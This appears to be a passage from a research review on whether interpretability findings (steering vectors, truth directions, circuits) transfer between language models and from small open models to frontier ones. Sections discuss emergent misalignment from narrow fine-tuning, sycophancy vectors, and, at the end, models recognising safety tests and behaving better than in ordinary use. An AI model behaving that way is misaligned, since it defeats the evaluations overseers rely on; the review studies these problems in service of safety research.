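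If two models are versions of the same pretrained model, a steering vector may work in both without any map. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that improve a model's answers to math problems, then added the vectors directly to other versions of the model. In the table, a score of 1 means the vectors helped the receiving model as much as its own vectors did, and a negative score means they made its answers worse.

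| Model | Base to instruction-tuned | Instruction-tuned to base | Maths version to instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 | 0.36 | −0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.28 | – |

Further training therefore preserves some directions, at least in part. This is little evidence about separately trained models, which don't share coordinates. The vectors may also do something simpler than their effect on accuracy suggests. In the maths version of Qwen2.5-7B, a vector trained for the last layer mainly made the model start its answer with "To", and adding that word to the prompt produced about 75% of the vector's benefit.

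### Three model families

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, moved directions for truthfulness and sentiment between three models from different developers: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted the maps between the models on 12,800 neutral texts. They used true and false answers to questions to study truthfulness, and reviews to study sentiment.

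They used different vectors for probing and steering. The steering vector was the mean difference **Δμ**, the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. The probes came from a family that also takes into account how much the activations vary within each group:

$$\mathbf{w}_\lambda\propto(\boldsymbol{\Sigma}+\lambda\mathbf{I})^{-1}\boldsymbol{\Delta\mu}$$

Here **Σ** is the covariance within the groups. A small λ reduces the weight of directions that vary for reasons unrelated to the concept, while a very large λ gives the mean difference. In all three models, the best probe had a smaller λ than the best steering vector. For truthfulness, the most extreme case, steering with the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering with the mean difference.

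The researchers measured a probe's performance *R* by how often a random example with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. They measured steering effect *S* by the change in the model's preference for true answers or positive words. To compare steering vectors fairly, they chose strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same small amount. They then compared each transferred vector with the receiving model's own:

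$$\rho_{\text{probe}}=\frac{R_{\text{transferred}}-\tfrac12}{R_{\text{own}}-\tfrac12},\qquad \rho_{\text{steer}}=\frac{S_{\text{transferred}}}{S_{\text{own}}}$$

| From and to | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama to Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen to Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
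| Qwen to Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

Probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance, and steering kept less than probing in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The researchers had decided in advance to count a ratio of at least 80% as strong sharing and one below 50% as weak sharing. By this standard, two comparisons showed strong sharing for both probing and steering, and one showed strong sharing for probing but weak sharing for steering. The other nine were inconclusive, mostly because the steering ratio fell between the two limits.

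The gap between probing and steering may be smaller than it looks, because probe scores near the maximum can hide losses. A probe with a score of 0.97 could lose a third of its separation between the two groups and still score about 0.90, which is 84% of its original above-chance performance. When Sadeghi and Becker measured the separation directly, probes kept 65% to 79% of it, which was more than steering kept in nine of the 12 comparisons. These comparisons also involve only three models, so one unusual model would affect many of them.

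The maps explained 13% to 47% of the variance on the truthfulness and sentiment texts, compared with 48% to 70% on neutral text. Some of the loss in steering may therefore come from inaccurate maps rather than differences between the models.

The choice of rule mattered in the controls. Probes sent into Gemma through the forward map kept at most 17% of their above-chance performance, and steering vectors did worse through the probe rule than through the forward map in all 12 comparisons. A rotation transferred probes about as well as the unrestricted map in ten comparisons, so the models' activations for these concepts may often differ by little more than a rotation.

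A transferred steering vector can work even when it doesn't match the receiving model's own vector. The sentiment vectors from Llama and Qwen kept about 70% of the steering effect in Gemma, but their cosine similarities with Gemma's own vector were −0.17 and −0.02. Gemma's vector was a poor probe for sentiment, so much of it probably had nothing to do with the concept. Successful transfer is therefore better evidence that the models use the concept similarly than that the usual method finds the same direction in each model.

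### Truth directions

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied truth directions in the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of LLaMA-2. They used simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. To find a direction, they subtracted the mean activation on false statements from the mean on true ones. Changing the activations along such directions could make a model treat false statements as true, and vice versa.

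A truth direction might instead track how probable a text is. For statements that a city is in a certain country, truth and the probability assigned by the 70B model correlated at 0.85. Adding "not" to the statements changed the correlation to −0.63, because the model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". A direction that only tracked probability would therefore tend to get negated statements wrong. As a further check, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on non-factual text with likely and unlikely endings.

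The direction varied with model size. In the 13B model, the direction separating true from false statements of the form "x is larger than y" was opposite to the one for "x is smaller than y". In the 70B model, both kinds of statement differed in the same direction. The 7B model grouped the statements by superficial features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". Marks and Tegmark suggest that larger models develop a more general representation of truth.

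*Truth is Universal* (2024) proposes that models represent truth along two directions, a general one and one that depends on whether the statement is negated. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found this pattern in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction fitted to affirmative statements scored 0.98 on other affirmative statements (guessing scores 0.5). It scored only 0.08 on negated statements, which means it ranked most false ones above true ones. A direction that combined both kinds scored 0.95 on the negated statements.

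Vicidomini also compared 14 small models from six families. He calculated a separate truth direction for each category of facts in each model, then measured the cosines between the categories' directions. These cosines can be compared across models without a map between the models, because each cosine is calculated within a single model. Agreement was positive for all 91 pairs of models and averaged 0.80 after correcting for measurement error. The arrangement of directions was absent from the models' input embeddings, so it arises in later processing.

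This is stronger evidence than finding a truth direction in each model, because the directions for different kinds of facts are also related in the same way across models. It still doesn't show that one model's truth direction would work in another, which Sadeghi and Becker tested.

### Emergent misalignment and character traits

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave harmfully on unrelated questions. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues reported that versions of Qwen2.5 fine-tuned on different harmful datasets had nearly the same misalignment direction, with cosines mostly above 0.8. Removing the direction found in one version from another reduced the second version's misaligned behaviour.

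In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that this agreement depends on the format of the training data. They fine-tuned Olmo-3.1-32B and Qwen2.5-32B on a wider range of datasets, including one of bad medical advice rewritten as code.

| Model | Training datasets compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
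| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic tastes as code | −0.12 |

They then tried removing two directions from the Olmo model trained on medical advice, which had given misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the model's own direction lowered the rate to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code version raised it to 15.3%. This is one test in one model, but it is a clear counterexample to the claim that a single misalignment direction works for every dataset.

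In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for shared components in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B, each trained on harmful advice about medicine, finance or sport. Three attention heads were among the five most important in all three versions. Replacing the outputs of each version's top five heads with the original model's cut the rate of misaligned answers from 39% to 23% for medicine, from 51% to 13% for finance and from 42% to 11% for sport. These results support the idea that the versions share components, but all three started from the same weights and were trained on advice. The results don't show that the same components matter after training on code, or that a separately trained model would have counterparts.

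In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned small models from four families (Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral) on the same insecure code. For each model, Syed subtracted the original model's mean activation from the fine-tuned model's to get a direction. Subtracting that direction from the fine-tuned model's activations while it generated answers reduced the number of answers containing unrequested code by 21 to 51 out of 115. Random directions of the same size had little effect in every model except Gemma.

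The same method therefore finds a working direction in several families, but it may not be a direction for misalignment. Syed mainly measured whether answers to ordinary questions contained code, which isn't necessarily harmful. As a control, he trained a Qwen model on secure code and found no measurable difference from the original. This suggests that insecure code caused the shift, but secure code may have changed the model less because it was closer to what the model already wrote.

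Syed also mapped each model's direction into the other three. Six of the 12 transferred directions reduced the number of answers with code, by 13 to 46. But in every case, a random direction or one at right angles to the transferred direction had at least half the effect, so the receiving models may simply have been sensitive to any disturbance. Syed fitted the maps on only 115 prompts, and better maps might produce more specific effects.

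Steering experiments need random directions as a control. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses both random directions and a map fitted to deliberately mismatched concepts as controls. It also tests its map on concepts that weren't used to fit it, so the fitting can't directly produce the match.

*Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Runjin Chen and colleagues, finds a direction for a character trait by comparing a model's activations under opposite instructions, such as to be evil or kind. It reports that narrow fine-tuning shifts models along such directions, which would help explain emergent misalignment. In 2026, Jiralerspong and Bricken used a crosscoder to transfer a vector for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, between Llama and Qwen. According to Syed, they did not compare the vector with random directions.

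Li and colleagues dispute that emergent misalignment is a general change of character. They found that fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts whose activations in the original model were closer to those of the training data. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.75 across four models. When the same models were instructed to be evil, it averaged −0.08 and ranged from −0.66 to 0.69. A trait direction obtained from instructions may therefore miss part of what fine-tuning changes.

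Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction also mediates refusal, a model's tendency to decline certain requests.

### Other reasons for agreement

Models from different developers often learn from similar text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show how such text could produce a truth direction. They trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tend to appear near each other, as do false ones. Recognising whether earlier statements are true then helps the model predict later ones. The model first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true statements from false ones linearly.

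If this also happens in large models, two of them could learn a truth direction from entirely different documents, as long as both datasets had this property. That would support universality only among models trained on text with the property, such as ordinary human text. None of the transfer experiments varied the pretraining data, so they can't separate its effect from a more general tendency to learn the same features.

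Similar training after pretraining could also make models agree, since all the models that Sadeghi and Becker compared had been trained to follow instructions. Such training isn't necessary for transfer within a family, because language steering also transferred between base versions of Gemma. No one has tested whether transfer between families works equally well without it.

Distillation is another possible explanation. Vicidomini's results did not support his prediction that shared distillation would explain why his models arranged their truth directions similarly, because two models trained without a teacher ranked above both distilled families. Nielsen and colleagues' experiment with bird pictures also showed that distillation doesn't guarantee similar representations. But models may also learn from one another indirectly, through text written by other models.

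The choice of examples may be the most serious problem for recurrence tests. Subtracting the mean activations of any two groups of texts gives a direction, whether or not the model uses the intended concept. If every model gets the same examples, the directions may agree because they all reflect the same unintended cue.

Vicidomini demonstrates this with pairs such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." He recorded the activations at the full stop, which is the same token in both sentences. When he left out the full stop and recorded at "star" and "planet" instead, a single direction did almost as well as a full probe in every model. This made truth look one-dimensional in all of them, but the result came from the words' identities, not from how the models represent truth.

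A probe that relies on a cue that true answers in one dataset happen to share can still work in another model that represents the same cue, even if the map between the models was fitted on neutral text. Sadeghi and Becker trained and tested their truthfulness probes on different questions from the same dataset, TruthfulQA. Testing the transferred probes on other kinds of true and false statements would show whether the models share a representation of truth or only of a cue that accompanies it in TruthfulQA.

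## Drawing conclusions about frontier models from smaller ones

The transfer experiments used models whose weights anyone can download. Most developers of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, keep the weights private. Outside researchers can read those models' answers but not their activations, so they study smaller open models and assume that some of their findings also hold in larger ones.

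Small models also take less compute to study, which is another reason to use them even when researchers have the weights of larger ones. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, used a fast approximate method to find circuits because more accurate methods need more runs as models grow. They still left out the two largest Pythia models. According to Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, well-known early work on language model circuits used two-layer transformers and a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters.

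### What each kind of universality permits

Universality can support several conclusions about a frontier model, and each requires the two models to share something different.

| Conclusion about the frontier model | What the models must share | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It represents the concept | The feature, in any form | Researchers may have no way to read it |
| The same method will find the concept | The feature, in a form the method can detect | The method may find a cue that accompanies the concept |
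| A direction from the small model will work after mapping | The way the concept relates to the rest of the activations | The map may be inaccurate on unusual text |
| It uses the same algorithm | The steps of the circuit | Different components may carry out the steps |
| The circuit has the same parts | The components and their roles | Even a retrained copy may differ |

Evidence for one conclusion may not support the others. For example, successfully transferring probes between model families doesn't show that the models use the same circuits. Transferring a probe requires activations from both models, so only people with access to a closed model's weights could do it.

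The last conclusion is the hardest to support. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers rarely test whether a circuit recurs in other models with the same architecture. If a circuit's parts vary between small models with the same architecture, there is little reason to expect the same parts in a frontier model.

Outsiders can still test some predictions on a closed model. Researchers can use the pizza algorithm to predict errors on particular pairs of numbers, and they might similarly use a circuit in a language model to predict which prompts will cause mistakes. If the closed model makes those mistakes, that is some evidence that it uses the same algorithm, although a different algorithm could fail on the same prompts.

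### Circuits in models of different sizes

The induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, is the best-supported case. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found that the attention heads in this circuit form during a short phase early in training. The phase looked the same when they trained some of their small models on a different dataset. In most of the Pythia models that Tigges and colleagues studied, these heads appeared after about 2 billion tokens of training, regardless of the model's size. Wang and colleagues' comparison with Mamba suggests that models with a different architecture also learn the same algorithm.

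Tigges and colleagues studied four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points in training. They defined a circuit as the smallest set of connections that keeps at least 80% of the model's performance when activations from a different input replace those on all other connections. They examined one task in detail. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". The circuit works in three steps:

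1. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice.
2. Inhibition heads use this information to direct other heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads copy "Mary" to the output, while copy-suppression heads make "John" less likely.

The researchers then measured how much each step depended on the expected heads in models with 160 million parameters or more. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. They stayed stable once the circuit had formed, even though individual heads changed roles. One head in Pythia-160M became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at about 30 billion. Another head stopped predicting the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", just as a head in a later layer took over that role.

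These results support the view that models share an algorithm but can carry it out with different components. Some details of the algorithm also varied between models. Pythia-160M had no heads specialised in detecting duplicate tokens, while the larger models did. Copy-suppression heads lowered the probability of the correct name in GPT-2 but helped Pythia models predict it. Larger models tended to have larger circuits, with correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task.

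The Pythia models are unusually similar. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (*Pythia*, 2023) trained all 16 on public data in the same order. Agreement between two sizes of Pythia is therefore weaker evidence about a frontier model than agreement between models from different developers. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one family and that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms.

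Even within a model family, a pattern can fail to hold in models just larger than those where researchers found it. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that 17% to 19% of attention heads had a known specialised role in models with 124 million to 410 million parameters. A separate count, based on how selectively heads responded in an induction test, gave similar figures for two sizes of Pythia but not for larger models.

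| Model | Share of heads above the selectivity threshold |
|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 18.1% |
| Pythia-410M | 18.5% |
| Pythia-1B | 25.8% |
| OLMo-1B | 4.7% |
| OLMoE | 27.3% |

The paper describes the constant share as a property of a model family, but the pattern did not hold for Pythia-1B, the next size up in the same family as the first two models.

### Differences between families

Models of similar size can also have different circuits. *Beyond Patching* (2026) compares GPT-2 small with Pythia-160M on tasks that include numerical comparison, such as completing a range of years with an end year later than the start year. In GPT-2 small, this computation was concentrated in two attention heads. Pythia-160M used five heads and part of its last feed-forward layers, which also helped make verbs agree with their subjects. Factual recall was highly localised in both models.

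In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compared three sizes of Pythia with three sizes of Qwen2.5. For each task, Venkatesh removed attention heads one at a time and counted how many it took to cut the model's performance by 80%.

| Model | Identifying the right name | Continuing a repeated sequence | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
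| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The factual recall column uses questions that all three models in a family could answer. The paper's text gives the figure for the smallest Qwen model as eight, but its table gives a different number.

A model's family predicted these counts better than its size did. Venkatesh attributes this to grouped-query attention, in which several attention heads share keys and values. Queries and keys determine which earlier tokens a head reads, and values determine what it copies from them. Each Pythia head has its own keys and values, but the 12 heads in a layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B share two sets. If many frontier models use similar designs, as Venkatesh notes, their circuits may be easier to study than their size suggests.

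The counts are not directly comparable, however, because removing one shared set of values in Qwen2.5-1.5B disrupts six heads, while each removal in Pythia disrupts only one. In the two larger Qwen models, the most important head for both names and facts was in the first layer. Removing it may have damaged the processing of text in general, rather than a circuit for either task. Measuring the damage on unrelated tasks would help to distinguish the two. Venkatesh also acknowledges that the two families differ in their training data and methods, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of attention design.

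Circuit size also depends on how a circuit is defined. Tigges and colleagues counted the components needed to preserve performance, while Venkatesh counted the removals needed to destroy it. A large circuit can fail when one component is removed, so a single critical head does not imply a small circuit. In Pythia-160M, Venkatesh had to remove 135 of the 144 attention heads to disrupt factual recall, but *Beyond Patching* identifies a single head that affected factual recall and had little effect on other tasks. Both results can be right if that head is specific to factual recall but the model can recall many facts without it.

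The method used to find circuits can also change how model families compare. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measures how much the circuits for two tasks overlap. With one method, when circuits contained the top 10% of components, the overlap was 83% and 88% for two Gemma models and 45% to 49% for Llama and Qwen models. With another method, it was between 11% and 31% for every model. A researcher using only the first method could mistake an effect of the method for a special property of Gemma.

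The circuit found in a model can also depend on the inputs used to find it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares circuits found in Pythia models using tokens of different frequencies. The circuits differed, but in every model above 70 million parameters, heads with the typical induction pattern were over-represented among the heads that recurred across circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads with this pattern recurred. Two circuits can therefore contain different components even when their main mechanism is the same.

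### Two models of computer code

*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) compared two code models from different developers, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B. It covered 58 Python concepts and 57 Rust concepts, such as loops and imports. For each concept, Wilam wrote some prompts that used it and others that contained its keyword without using the concept, for example in a comment.

Let *A* be the set of units that are active on all the prompts using a concept, and *B* the corresponding set for the keyword prompts. The concept fraction is the share of units in *A* that are not in *B*:

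$$\text{concept fraction}=\frac{|A\setminus B|}{|A|}$$

If 100 units are active for loops and 80 of them are also active for the keyword alone, the concept fraction is 0.2.

The concepts ranked similarly in Qwen and DeepSeek, with correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But the concept fraction peaked around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 of 32 in DeepSeek. In the circuits for six Python concepts, including import and break, Qwen had many active units in its second and third layers, while DeepSeek had almost none until layers 10 to 12.

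Wilam concludes that universality applies to what models represent but not to where or how they process it. The agreement is weaker than this wording suggests. Both models gave relatively many units to the same concepts, but those units may represent them differently. Some keywords are also more ambiguous than others, which could produce similar rankings in models with different features.

The differences between layers may also come partly from the measurement. Wilam counted a unit in either model as active if its activation exceeded 0.5 in size. If one model's activations are generally larger, its units will pass this threshold in different layers even if the computation is similar. Wilam tested the effect of removing units only for Qwen on Python, where four of seven concepts gave clear results in the expected direction.

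Despite these limits, researchers should search again for the right layer when they move to a new model, because a probe that works best in layer 18 of one model may work best in a very different layer of another. They can't run this search on a closed model.

### Checks on much larger models

Lieberum and colleagues worked at Google DeepMind, so they could study the company's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla directly. Chinchilla was much larger than the models in most earlier circuit research, though it is no longer a frontier model. They examined how it answers multiple-choice questions, where it must work out which answer is correct and then give its letter.

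The usual methods worked. Thirty-two of the 5,120 attention heads and 13 of the 80 feed-forward layers accounted for 80% of the direct positive effect on the correct letter. When the researchers copied these components' activations from one question into another, the model mostly gave the first question's answer.

Experience with small models was a less reliable guide to the algorithm. The most important heads attended directly to the letters, and other heads helped them select one by first gathering information from the text of the correct answer. The researchers say one might have expected something like the induction circuit, in which the model attaches each letter to the text of its answer and then attends to the correct text to recover the letter.

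The explanation of these heads was also incomplete. The researchers found that they could compress the signals the heads use to choose a letter into three dimensions without loss of performance. They suspected that these dimensions represented an item's position in a list, such as "second item". If so, the compressed signals should have worked equally well for any labels. When random letters replaced A, B, C and D, the compressed signals recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance, so the representation must also depend on the particular letters.

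Later work on Anthropic's models has had similarly mixed results. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues showed that SAEs could also extract interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model far larger than the one in which Bricken and colleagues had found the Arabic feature. But Lindsey and colleagues found in 2025, according to Venkatesh, that circuits in larger language models are denser and harder to isolate.

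Tools for tracing circuits can also miss the parts that researchers want to compare. Attribution graphs show how features influence one another and the output, but the original versions left out how attention moves information between tokens, according to the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research. Many of the best-known small-model circuits consist mainly of attention heads, so the original graphs could not show whether a larger model had the same circuits. A newer version includes some of this information.

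### Ten open families and an eleventh model

Suppose researchers find the same feature in all ten open model families they examine, and want to know how likely it is that a closed model from an eleventh family has it too.

If the families are independent draws from one population, the finding is strong evidence. Let *p* be the share of all families with the feature. The probability that ten out of ten have it is *p*¹⁰, which is below 5% if *p* is less than about 0.74. So the researchers can be fairly confident that at least 74% of families have the feature. If every value of *p* seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability that the eleventh family has it is

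$$\frac{10+1}{10+2}\approx 92\%$$

Real model families are not independent, because many share training text or were trained on another model's answers. If the ten families fell into three groups whose members always agreed because of these shared influences, the researchers would have only three independent observations.

| Independent observations, all positive | Lower limit for *p* (95% confidence) | Probability for the next independent case |
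|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 92% |
| 3 | 37% | 80% |
| 1 | 5% | 67% |

The true number is hard to estimate because developers rarely disclose all their training data. Adding models of other sizes from the same family helps little if they were all trained on the same text in the same order, as the Pythia models were.

Shared influences can still make a prediction about a particular model more reliable. If a feature comes from ordinary web text and the closed model also learned from web text, the closed model will probably have the feature. Finding the feature in the ten open families would then be good evidence that the closed model has it, but poor evidence that networks in general learn it. Distillation supports such a prediction less strongly, because it doesn't guarantee similar representations.

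The larger problem is that a frontier model is not a random eleventh family. It may be much bigger and have had far more training of a different kind. Suppose there is a 20% chance that one of these differences matters, and that the feature would then be present only half the time. The probability falls from 92% to about 83%:

$$0.8\times0.92+0.2\times0.5\approx0.83$$

Testing more small models could raise the 92%, but it wouldn't reduce the 20%. To do that, researchers would have to test models that differ from the small ones in the same relevant way as frontier models do, such as open models of increasing size or models with more reinforcement learning.

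### What a small model cannot show

Researchers can't find the circuit for a task by studying a model too small to do it. On four-option multiple-choice questions, the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Chinchilla chose the right letter 25% and 26% of the time, about chance, while the 70-billion-parameter version was right 68% of the time. The 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better, at 32%, when researchers compared the probabilities it assigned to the text of each answer instead of the letters. It seems to have stored some of the knowledge but lacked the ability to match an answer to its letter. Studying it would have revealed nothing about the attention heads that do this matching in the largest model.

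Size may not be the only reason for such gaps. Lieberum and colleagues think the smaller models probably failed because multiple-choice questions were rare in the training data, not because the task is inherently hard for networks. Researchers could train a small model on many such questions and study the circuit it learns, but that circuit might differ from the one a larger model develops during general training.

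Researchers also can't learn what later training adds by studying small models that have only been pretrained. Tigges and colleagues studied only pretraining, while developers give frontier models extensive further training, including reinforcement learning on long tasks. Such training may preserve a direction, change its effect or create new behaviour. Sinii and colleagues' steering vectors transferred unevenly even between versions of one pretrained model. Differences could be larger between models that have had more reinforcement learning and do not share their pretraining.

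Awareness of being tested is especially hard to study in smaller models. A capable model might recognise a safety test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. A small model that can't tell a test from ordinary use doesn't show this behaviour, so researchers can't use it to find the features or circuits involved. They can instruct or train a small model to behave well only during tests, but a probe fitted to that model may detect the instruction or the effects of the training instead of awareness of being tested.

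If researchers then moved this probe into a frontier model and the probe detected nothing, the model might not recognise tests, or it might represent the concept in a way the probe can't read. To tell which, they would need examples in which they already knew that the frontier model had recognised a test.
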